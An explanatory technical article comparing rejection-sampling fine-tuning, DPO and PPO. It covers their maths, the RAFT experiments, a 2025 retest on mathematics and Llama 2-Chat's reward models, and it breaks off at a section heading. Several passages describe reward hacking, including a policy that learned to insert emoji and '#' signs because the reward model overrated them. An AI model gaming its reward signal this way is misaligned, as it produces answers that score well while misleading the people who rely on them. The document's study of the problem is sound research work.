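# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO and PPO in published post-training recipes

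## What do rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO and PPO do with a reward model's scores?

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. In pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters until it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) well. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with a second one, as an exam paper would. Post-training first teaches the model to answer, then tries to make its answers good. The second step requires a measure of quality that a computer can apply millions of times. For chat models, that measure has mostly been a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.

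Published recipes use a reward model's scores in three main ways. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples many answers and trains on the best one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, trains repeatedly on the scores themselves, using answers the model has just produced. The reasons developers give for preferring one method to another mostly follow from what each method computes.

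### From imitation to a reward model

A language model amounts to a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning has a word for such a distribution, a policy, and the post-training literature has taken it over. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the policy prompts with good answers attached and minimizes the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

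where θ stands for the model's parameters and the sum runs over the answer's tokens. This is ordinary next-token prediction with one change. Developers usually mask the prompt out of the loss, as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on post-training, explains, so that the model learns how to respond and not how to ask.

SFT needs someone to write the good answers. Judging is cheaper: Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, note that people's relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. So developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. To turn such records into scores they assume a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y, the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is

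$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The usual reward model is a copy of a language model with one extra linear layer that outputs a scalar at the end of the answer. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' choices:

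$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

This loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt would not change it. A score of 2.1 therefore means nothing alone, and comparing it with a score from another prompt is risky. The scores can also be wrong. In *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), a reward model trained on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons agreed with the annotators on 75.48% of held-out pairs. A method that optimizes strongly for such scores will sooner or later produce answers that the reward model rates highly and people do not, a failure known as reward hacking.

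### Best-of-n sampling, and training on its winners

The simplest use of a reward model involves no training. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the policy, scores them all and returns the top one:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n} r(x, y_i), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x).$$

Best-of-n sampling works well but takes about n times as much compute as ordinary generation for every query. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does the extra sampling only during training. Developers sample n answers to each prompt in a batch from the current model, keep the answer the reward model scores highest, and run SFT on the answers they kept. The loss is the SFT cross-entropy with the kept answer y* in place of a human-written one. In the RAFT version, the improved model then generates answers for the next batch, and the cycle repeats until the reward stops rising. The recipe has few settings.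 Lambert gives typical values of 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, at a sampling temperature of 0.7 to 1.0 so that the answers differ enough to be worth choosing between.

A developer could select the best answer to each prompt, or pool all the answers and keep the highest scores overall. Pooling skews the dataset toward prompts that happen to score high, which tend to be the easy ones. This happens because a reward model can add a different constant to each prompt's scores without changing how it ranks the answers to that prompt. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four answers each, the top five overall include two answers to one prompt and none to another. Selecting the best answer to each prompt avoids the problem.

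### PPO and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning uses the score directly as a quantity to maximize, but with a brake. The objective, as Rafailov and colleagues write it, is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

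Here π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model that training started from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, in nats (natural-log units). At one nat, the policy's own answers are typically about 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on that movement. The penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is reasonably accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

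Since the policy produces discrete tokens, nobody can differentiate the score through the sampling step, and this is why reinforcement learning comes in. One PPO cycle runs as follows:

1. The current policy generates answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the training code subtracts β(log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)) from the score.
3. A second trained network, the critic or value function, estimates how much reward to expect at each token of the answer.
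4. The update raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than the critic expected and lowers the probability of those that led to less. PPO limits how far a single update can shift the policy.
5. The answers go in the bin, and the updated policy generates new ones.

So the reward model's scores train two networks here, the policy and the value function, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

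### DPO: the same objective without the loop

Rafailov and colleagues began from the objective that PPO maximizes and used the fact that it has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, there to make the probabilities add up to one, and for a language model that sum is hopelessly large. But take logarithms, solve for the reward, and the formula becomes r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so log Z(x) cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

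$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right).$$

The DPO loss is the reward-modeling loss with the policy's own log-ratio in place of the score. Its gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Each pair gets a weight between 0 and 1, which is larger the more the log-ratios favor the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

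The original form of DPO doesn't use a reward model, because the preference pairs come directly from human annotators. Many recipes add one to label the pairs. They sample several answers to each prompt, score them with the reward model, and pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, treating the higher as preferred. DPO then trains on these pairs without using the scores.

### Eight answers to one prompt

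Suppose the prompt asks why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator than on the counter. The SFT model writes eight answers, A to H, and a reward model gives them the invented scores below. To make the methods easier to compare, PPO starts from the same eight answers, although real runs commonly draw one answer per prompt. The critic predicts a reward of 0.4, the average of the eight scores, whereas in real runs it makes an estimate at every token. At the first update the policy still equals the reference, so the KL penalty is zero.

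| Answer | Score | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | DPO on best and worst | PPO: score minus expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | unused | unused | −0.1 |
| B | 1.7 | unused | unused | +1.3 |
| C | −0.9 | unused | unused | −1.3 |
| D | 2.1 | training target | chosen | +1.7 |
| E | 0.6 | unused | unused | +0.2 |
| F | −1.8 | unused | rejected | −2.2 |
| G | 1.4 | unused | unused | +1.0 |
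| H | −0.2 | unused | unused | −0.6 |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains on D and discards the other seven answers, so its loss treats F, the worst, the same as B, which scored only 0.4 below D. That gap implies that a judge would prefer D to B only 60% of the time. The size of the scores has no effect either, and the training data would be identical if D had scored 210 instead of 2.1. Dong and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes the method less sensitive to the scale of the reward, and they conjecture that the method also copes better with noise in the scores.

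DPO uses D and F. At the start both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69, and the pair's weight is one half. Take β = 0.1 and suppose that after some training D's log-probability has risen by 1 relative to the reference while F's has fallen by 2. The margin inside σ is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and the loss has dropped to 0.55. If instead D's log-probability has fallen by 1 and F's by 4, the margin and the loss are the same, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of the same course, warns of this risk and points to a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter model in which the margin widened while the chosen answer's probability could still drift down.

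PPO uses all eight answers to update the policy, making four more likely and four less likely, each in proportion to how far its score is from the critic's prediction. The size of the scores therefore does matter here, and a badly scaled reward model can disrupt training. PPO then discards the eight answers, and the new policy writes a ninth, I, which scores 2.6. If the policy now gives I a log-probability 2 nats higher than the reference does, the penalty subtracts 0.1 × 2, leaving a reward of 2.4. The other two methods would train on an answer like I only if the developers ran another round.

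### How far one round can move the policy

One can calculate in advance how far best-of-n moves the policy, which isn't possible with PPO. For a given prompt, an answer's rank u is the share of the policy's answers that score below it, so the ranks of randomly drawn answers are uniform between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring of n draws has rank at most t exactly when all n do, which has probability tⁿ, so its rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 8, the very best answers become eight times as probable, a median answer becomes one-sixteenth as probable, and an answer from the bottom half wins once in 256 draws of eight.

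The KL divergence is the winner's average of the logarithm of that factor:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi\big) = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

since the average of log u under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is −1/n. This comes to 1.20 nats at n = 8 and 2.43 at n = 30. Nearly quadrupling the sampling bill buys about 1.2 nats more.

For years papers quoted this expression as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in another way. The derivation above assumes that no answer turns up twice. If a model has just two equally likely answers, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds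 log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. At n = 8 the divergence is 0.67, while the formula gives 1.20. The formula is nearly exact when every answer has a probability far below 1/n². Long chat answers should easily meet that condition, but short factual replies do not. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose at around 20 samples from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

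Each of n + 1 draws from the same policy is equally likely to get the highest reward-model score, so the best of n draws beats another single draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 89% at n = 8 and 97% at n = 30. These limits apply to human judges only to the extent that the reward model agrees with them.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, connected this to reinforcement learning by showing that the best-of-n distribution is the exact solution of a KL-penalized objective of the kind PPO maximizes. The reward in that objective is, up to a small correction, the logarithm of the rank u, and the penalty coefficient β is 1/(n − 1). Choosing n therefore sets β, which is 1/7 for n = 8. The logarithm is steep at low ranks and nearly flat at high ones, so best-of-n works more by avoiding bad answers than by seeking out excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture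 that this makes it harder to hack.

All of this describes a round in which the fine-tuned policy exactly reproduces the best-of-n distribution. SFT on the winners moves the policy toward that distribution, since its gradient is the gradient of the forward KL divergence from best-of-n to the policy. But with finite data and training, the policy falls short. On a summarization task with a T5 language model and n = 8, Sessa and colleagues tracked where the policy's answers ranked and found that the forward-KL objective alone lagged behind a mixture of forward and backward KL.

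### Why repeated rounds go further

However long the SFT runs, a single round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning can make the policy only as good as best-of-n sampling from the model it started with, according to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026). A second round samples from the improved policy, so each of its n answers is already the best of n, and the best of those is the best of n² answers from the original model. After M exact rounds, the policy matches best-of-nᴹ sampling from the original model.

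With n = 8, the bound grows from 1.20 nats after one round to 3.17 after two (best of 64) and 5.24 after three (best of 512). Three rounds use 24 samples per prompt, while a single round with 30 samples has a bound of only 2.43 nats. Each round moves the policy at most 1.20 nats from where that round began, but the distances can't just be added, because later rounds sample answers that the first model would rarely have produced.

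The BOND experiments support this for the reward, at least on the summarization task. Sessa and colleagues compared single-target runs at n = 4, 8 and 16 with iterated runs that kept n at 2 or 4 and updated the sampling model every 1,000 steps. Reward leveled off in the single-target runs, sooner for smaller n, but kept rising in the iterated runs. Both approaches reached about the same reward at any given KL divergence, so iterating extended the curve without improving the trade-off between reward and KL. Iterating also doesn't correct the reward model's errors, and Sessa and colleagues expect too large an n to lead to over-optimization of the reward. They trained with their mixed objective rather than plain SFT, so these runs don't test repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning, though it should behave similarly.

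### Structural differences

*Breadth of sampling.* Rejection sampling is good at finding answers near the top of what a policy can write. The chance of getting at least one answer in the policy's top 5% is 79% with 30 samples, compared with 5% with a single sample. PPO samples few answers per prompt, but from a policy that keeps improving. Meta's Llama 2 team described this contrast as breadth against depth.

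Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gets no signal from bad answers, and there is some evidence that this hurts its results. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports that plain SFT on best-of-n winners, though valid in theory, used data inefficiently and improved only marginally on the starting model. Its alternative was to train on the best and worst answers together. DPO and PPO both lower the probability of bad answers, and DPO can do this so strongly that the probability of the good answer falls too, as in the example above.

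The three methods also differ in how fresh their training data are. PPO trains on answers from the current policy. A round of rejection sampling trains on answers from the model as it was when the round began, and a DPO dataset may contain answers from a different model entirely. Dong and colleagues cite theory from offline reinforcement learning that training on a fixed dataset succeeds only if the data cover what the best policy would do, so they sample from the model itself. Lambert thinks DPO's fixed dataset gives it a slightly lower performance ceiling than online reinforcement learning. Developers can refresh the data for rejection sampling or DPO by running more rounds, so the difference is one of degree and depends on the recipe as much as on the loss.

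The methods differ most in *memory* use. PPO typically holds four models at once: the policy, the reference, the critic and the reward model. At two bytes per parameter, four 70-billion-parameter models take 560 GB for their weights alone, though developers can choose a smaller reward model or critic. DPO needs the policy and the reference, but the reference never changes, so developers can cache its log-probabilities before training, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory by about half. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning loads one model at a time, first the policy to write the answers, then the reward model to score them, then the policy again for SFT. Dong and colleagues observe that anyone with the hardware to run SFT on a model can also run RAFT on it.

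## How did rejection-sampling fine-tuning fare against PPO in the RAFT experiments?

In theory, a few rounds of best-of-n selection can change a policy substantially. In April 2023, Dong and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology released RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), one of the first detailed open tests of this idea against PPO. PPO was then the usual way to optimize a chat model for a reward model's scores, but they considered it unstable, inefficient and memory-intensive.

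The RAFT paper claims four advantages for the method. RAFT trains by ordinary SFT, so it should be more stable than reinforcement learning. It saves memory by loading one model at a time. It works with any generator whose samples a reward function can score, including image models. Developers can also inspect the selected answers before training starts.

To support the claim about other generators, they tested RAFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that produces poor images at 256 × 256 pixels. With an automatic aesthetic score as the reward, RAFT fixed this in 8.4 minutes on one GPU. DDPO, a reinforcement learning method for image models, took 415 minutes to reach similar scores.

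Inspecting the selected answers had already helped Dong and colleagues fix a problem before they published. In an earlier version of the chat experiment, the reward model scored answers too highly if they contained emoji or the # sign, and the policy soon began inserting both at random. The researchers noticed because the diversity statistics of the selected answers dropped quickly, and they cleaned or deleted the affected samples. Anyone running PPO can log answers too, but they have to fix such a problem through the reward, because PPO learns from whatever the policy has just written.

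### The experiment

The chat experiment used LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations in which annotators marked one of two answers as more helpful or less harmful. Dong and colleagues first ran SFT on the preferred answers in the 112,000 training examples. RAFT and PPO both started from that SFT model and used a reward model built on the 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA. In each round, RAFT drew 2,048 prompts, sampled n answers of at most 128 tokens to each, and trained for two epochs on the answer the reward model scored highest for each prompt. With n = 32, each round discarded 63,488 of 65,536 answers. Runs leveled off after 10 to 18 rounds.

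The RAFT experiments used TRL, an open-source library, for PPO. Full-weight PPO training ran out of memory on the eight 48 GB GPUs, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Both methods used a 3-billion-parameter reward model because PPO did not have enough memory for the 13-billion-parameter version, which agreed with the annotators on about 82% of validation pairs, six points more than the smaller one. RAFT could have used the larger model, so the comparison left out one of its practical advantages.

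| Model | Mean reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT starting point | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 |
| RAFT, n = 8, temperature 1.0 | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, n = 32, temperature 1.0 | 2.294 | 4.031 |
| RAFT, n = 32, temperature 0.85 | 2.329 | 3.953 |

The rewards are averages over 4,608 held-out prompts. Perplexity here measures how well the model predicts the answers that annotators preferred, with lower values meaning better prediction. A value of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if four tokens were equally likely. Dong and colleagues used perplexity to detect whether a policy was losing fluency as its reward rose.

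The headline comparison sets RAFT with n = 32 and temperature 1.0 against PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1. RAFT had a higher reward (2.294 vs. 2.077) and a lower perplexity (4.031 vs. 4.156). The reward gap of 0.217 is modest, since under the Bradley–Terry formula it means that a judge would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 55% of the time. The scores also come from the reward model that both methods were trained to optimize. Both methods scored above the annotators' preferred answers in the dataset, which averaged 1.873, so a higher score could reflect better answers or more exploitation of the reward model.

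Dong and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 and seven human evaluators compare answers to 100 prompts. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and the humans saw the pairs without labels. Against the headline PPO run, GPT-4 favored RAFT on 65 prompts and PPO on 32, while the humans favored RAFT on 66 and PPO on 14, with 20 ties. Against the PPO run with the weaker KL penalty, GPT-4 favored RAFT by a similar 69 to 28, but the humans favored it by only 44 to 32. If evaluators had no preference, a split at least that uneven among 76 decided pairs would come up about one time in five.

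Length also complicates the verdicts. RAFT's answers were longer than PPO's, 156 against 128 on the paper's measure. GPT-4 was supposed to disregard length but also weigh depth and level of detail, and it's hard to do both.

RAFT was faster than PPO. Averaged over three runs, it converged in 5 hours with n = 8, 6.05 hours with n = 16 and 7.05 hours with n = 32. Quadrupling n from 8 to 32 added only about 40% to the time, partly because runs with a larger n needed fewer rounds. The fastest PPO run, with a KL coefficient of 0.01, took about 8.7 hours even though it trained only the low-rank matrices.

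### What n, temperature and the KL penalty changed

At a temperature of 0.85, raising the number of samples per prompt, n, from 8 to 16 to 32 lifted the final reward from 2.180 to 2.251 to 2.329, while perplexity stayed at 3.953. Dong and colleagues expected diminishing returns. For rewards bounded by B, they show that the average score of best-of-n exceeds that of a single draw by at most B√(log n / 2), so going from 8 to 32 samples raises that bound by only 29%.

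Temperature mattered less. With n = 8, raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the final reward from 2.198 to 2.143 and made the vocabulary more varied. The RAFT paper recommends the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensibly, with a larger n to recover the lost reward.

In the same experiment, best-of-8 sampling from the SFT model at temperature 1.0 reached an average reward of 2.48 before any RAFT training, while the finished RAFT model reached 2.143. With n = 32, the figures were 3.43 and 2.294. A single round that exactly reproduced the best-of-n distribution would have matched the best-of-n reward, but RAFT fell short of it after ten or more rounds. The comparison is rough because Dong and colleagues tested the finished models with different sampling settings, but the shortfall is large. Two epochs of SFT on 2,048 selected responses evidently transfer only part of the gain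 from selection.

RAFT can use the same KL penalty as PPO by subtracting it from each answer's score before ranking. At n = 8, a penalty of β = 0.1 kept the policy closer to where it started but lowered reward from 2.143 to 2.029, while perplexity hardly changed. With PPO, however, weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 raised reward slightly and perplexity from 4.156 to 4.469. RAFT had the better trade-off between reward and perplexity at rewards above 1.85. Dong and colleagues concede that PPO may be the better tool below that level, because RAFT's first SFT rounds change the model quite abruptly.

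RAFT was no less vulnerable than PPO to an inaccurate reward model. To test this, Dong and colleagues trained two weaker reward models, based on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, and treated the 3-billion-parameter model's scores as the true reward. With both methods, the true reward rose and then fell while the weak model's score leveled off or kept climbing. Under the GPT-2 reward model, RAFT reached a much higher peak in true reward than PPO, then lost much of it as training continued. They advise stopping early, around the point where the measured reward flattens.

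RAFT can also train one model on another's selected answers, which PPO can't. GPT-Neo-2.7B, which had not gone through SFT, started at a reward of −1.23 and reached 0.210 when trained on its own best answers. Trained on the answers selected during a RAFT run of LLaMA-7B, it reached 0.739, nearly the reward of LLaMA-7B after SFT, and used slightly more varied language. Meta did the same on a larger scale later that year, running rejection sampling only with its 70-billion-parameter chat model and fine-tuning the smaller ones on the selected answers, according to *Llama 2* (2023).

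### How fair was the comparison?

PPO trained low-rank adapters while RAFT updated all the weights, but this may not have hurt PPO much. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) reports a win rate of 47.5% for PPO with adapters on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated judges, against 46.7% for a published model that PPO had trained with full weights. Both runs used the same KL penalty and batch size, but the adapter run was longer, at 100 steps against the equivalent of 40, and the data were not HH-RLHF.

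The more serious worry is how well PPO was tuned. Dong and colleagues report searching over three KL coefficients and two learning rates, and their appendix adds a choice of either one or four update epochs. They left most other settings at the library's defaults, including those for sampling answers. PPO is notoriously sensitive to these settings, and a group trying to show that it is hard to tune has little incentive to search further.

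The result also depends on which runs are compared. The PPO run with the weaker penalty and RAFT at n = 8 reached nearly the same reward (2.16 and 2.143), though RAFT had lower perplexity (3.921 against 4.469). RAFT led in reward at larger n.

A test of noisy rewards has a similar weakness. When Dong and colleagues added random errors to the scores, RAFT with n = 32 learned about as well as before, while PPO converged more slowly and ended with a lower true reward. They reason, sensibly, that an error sometimes promotes a second-best answer, but the selected set still scores well above the policy's average. However, they ran this test without first shifting the rewards so that PPO starts near zero, a step they say elsewhere usually makes PPO more stable.

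The RAFT experiments do not include DPO, which appeared in May 2023, a month after RAFT, and the revised paper did not add it. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) included DPO and kept a learned reward model when it tested several methods on HH-RLHF with Llama-7B, among other models and datasets. Its preferred method, RLOO, samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces each one according to how far its reward exceeds the average of the others, with no critic. RLOO beat PPO, DPO and RAFT on every dataset and model tested, and was more robust than RAFT to noisy rewards and changes in the KL penalty. Even REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points in win rate. If PPO is that weak in this setting, RAFT's 2023 win over it is poor evidence that fine-tuning on the highest-reward samples beats online reinforcement learning in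 general.

### The retest of 2025

Two years later, RAFT's lead researchers, who had since moved to iterative DPO for chat models, tested the method again on mathematics. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT with PPO and with GRPO, the method used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it needs no critic.

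In this retest, the rewards came from a program instead of a learned reward model. The program compared each final answer with the known solution and returned 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. RAFT then keeps the correct answers without ranking them, and if all the samples are wrong it has nothing useful to learn from. There is also no imperfect reward model for the policy to exploit. The retest is therefore evidence about how well the training methods learn, but hardly any about the 2023 questions of noisy scores, reward hacking and fluency.

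Xiong and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts at a time from about 860,000 math problems, with four answers per prompt, and tuned every method. The table gives the average accuracy over three math benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not reported |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
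| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT and PPO scored the same on the Qwen model, and PPO scored one point higher on the LLaMA model. Iterative DPO scored lower than both, but it ran on a different codebase, so its score is harder to compare.

RAFT++ is a small modification that closes most of the gap to GRPO. During each iteration the policy takes several training steps on the same batch of answers, so by the later steps it is no longer the model that wrote them. RAFT++ corrects for this by replacing the log-probability of each token in a correct answer with

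$$\min\big(s_t,\ 1+\epsilon\big), \qquad s_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where π_old is the policy that sampled the answer. With ε = 0.2, a token stops contributing once its probability has risen by more than 20% since sampling. This is PPO's own limit on updates, applied with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, so the line between rejection-sampling fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gets thin here. The limit matters: with the ratio but no cap, the method did worse than plain RAFT. Ahmadian and colleagues had found the cap dispensable in their chat experiments, where it took effect less than 5% of the time. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the rare cases are the damaging ones.

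The near-tie with GRPO depends on RAFT drawing fresh answers at every iteration. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) instead sampled answers from Qwen3-4B-Base once, before training, with 192 answers to each of at most 100 counting puzzles. Fine-tuning on the correct answers barely changed the model's accuracy, and GRPO on the same puzzles finished 8.4 to 10.9 points ahead. Three rounds of resampling recovered 3.2 points of the widest gap. Easy puzzles dominated the selected data because the base model solves them more often. In the mixed-difficulty set, only 595 of 7,961 correct answers were to hard puzzles. Chaudhry tested one small model on one synthetic task, and does not regard the result as contradicting the 2025 retest.

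RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and it fell behind. Xiong and colleagues traced this to the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are, which had by then dropped much faster than under GRPO. Training only on successes makes the policy repeat what already works, so it tries fewer new solutions. When they raised the cap on token probabilities from 20% to 28%, entropy held up better and the later results improved. The methods may differ only in how fast they lose variety. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves for a toy model of reasoning that RAFT, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO all end up concentrating on common solution paths and losing rare ones when rewards are simply right or wrong and there is no KL penalty.

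Training on wrong answers helped less than one might expect. Plain REINFORCE, which lowers the probability of every wrong answer, scored below RAFT++ on both models. Most of its gap with GRPO came from prompts on which all four answers were wrong. GRPO ignores these automatically because every reward equals the average. When Xiong and colleagues removed the prompts whose answers were all wrong or all right, REINFORCE did as well as GRPO, scoring 56.4 on the Qwen model and 28.5 on the LLaMA model.

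## Why did Llama 2-Chat start with rejection sampling and add PPO later?

In July 2023, three months after the RAFT paper, Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, along with an unusually detailed account of their training. After SFT, Meta used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which involves collecting preferences, fitting a reward model to them and optimizing the policy for its scores. This produced five successive versions, numbered RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. According to *Llama 2*, the team used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning until V4, and after that ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampled checkpoint. The paper explains how the two methods differ but gives no direct reason for the order, so a reader has to infer it from remarks elsewhere in the paper, an interview with one of the project's leaders and the engineering details.

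### Comparisons instead of written answers

Many of the researchers at first preferred human-written answers, which carry a denser signal than a choice between two answers, and they saw reinforcement learning as unstable and rather obscure. Meta collected 27,540 written examples for SFT. The team then compared 180 of them by hand with samples from the resulting model and was surprised to find that the model's answers were often competitive with the human ones, so it moved most of its annotation effort to preference comparisons.

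Thomas Scialom, one of the project's leaders, said on the Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 713* (September 2023) that with an infinite budget he might still prefer written answers, but that choosing between two answers takes far less time. He also argued that selection can make a model better than its annotators. A model that imitates even the best annotator will imitate that annotator's mistakes, but if it answers ten times, some of the answers will match the annotator's best work, and training can favor those. The paper's charts of reward scores partly support this argument, since the worst answers gradually disappear from version to version. Sessa and colleagues' later analysis of best-of-n predicts the same pattern.

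Annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two different variants of the model, and marked the one they preferred as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better than the other. The comparisons came in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. They totaled 1,418,091, about eight and a half times the size of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets combined, and 45% arrived in the last three batches. Before each new version, the team gathered fresh comparisons of the latest models' answers, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the policy starts writing answers unlike those in its training data. As the models improved, the annotators' job got harder, and the share of near-ties rose sharply.

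### Two reward models

A single reward model has trouble learning to judge both helpfulness and safety, because a response such as instructions for making a bomb may be helpful but unsafe. Meta therefore trained a separate reward model for each. It started both from checkpoints of the chat model so that their knowledge would match the policy's. The team feared that a mismatch could lead a reward model to favor hallucinations.

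The training loss was the Bradley–Terry loss with one addition, a margin m that depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - m\big).$$

The team tested a small set of margins, from 1 for "significantly better" down to 0 for a near-tie, and a large set, from 3 down to 0. Accuracy on the helpfulness test set rose only slightly, from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with the small set and 62.9% with the large one. An auxiliary loss for the safety model had a larger effect, raising the share of unsafe answers it detected, at a score threshold of 0.5, from 73.0% to 90.4%.

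The final models agreed with Meta's annotators as follows, in percent of held-out pairs:

| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |

Meta's helpfulness reward model was 63% accurate overall, compared with 75.48% for the reward model in the RAFT experiments, but Meta's test pairs were harder. The model reached 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, and on Meta's pairs it beat GPT-4, which got 58.6% when asked to pick the better answer. Most of its errors were on pairs that the annotators could barely separate, and the team argues that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the policy. That is plausible for rejection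 sampling, where mistaking the second-best of many answers for the best does little harm.

As a side effect, the margins pushed reward scores toward two extremes, especially when the margin was large. The team notes that PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution.

### One large selection step per version

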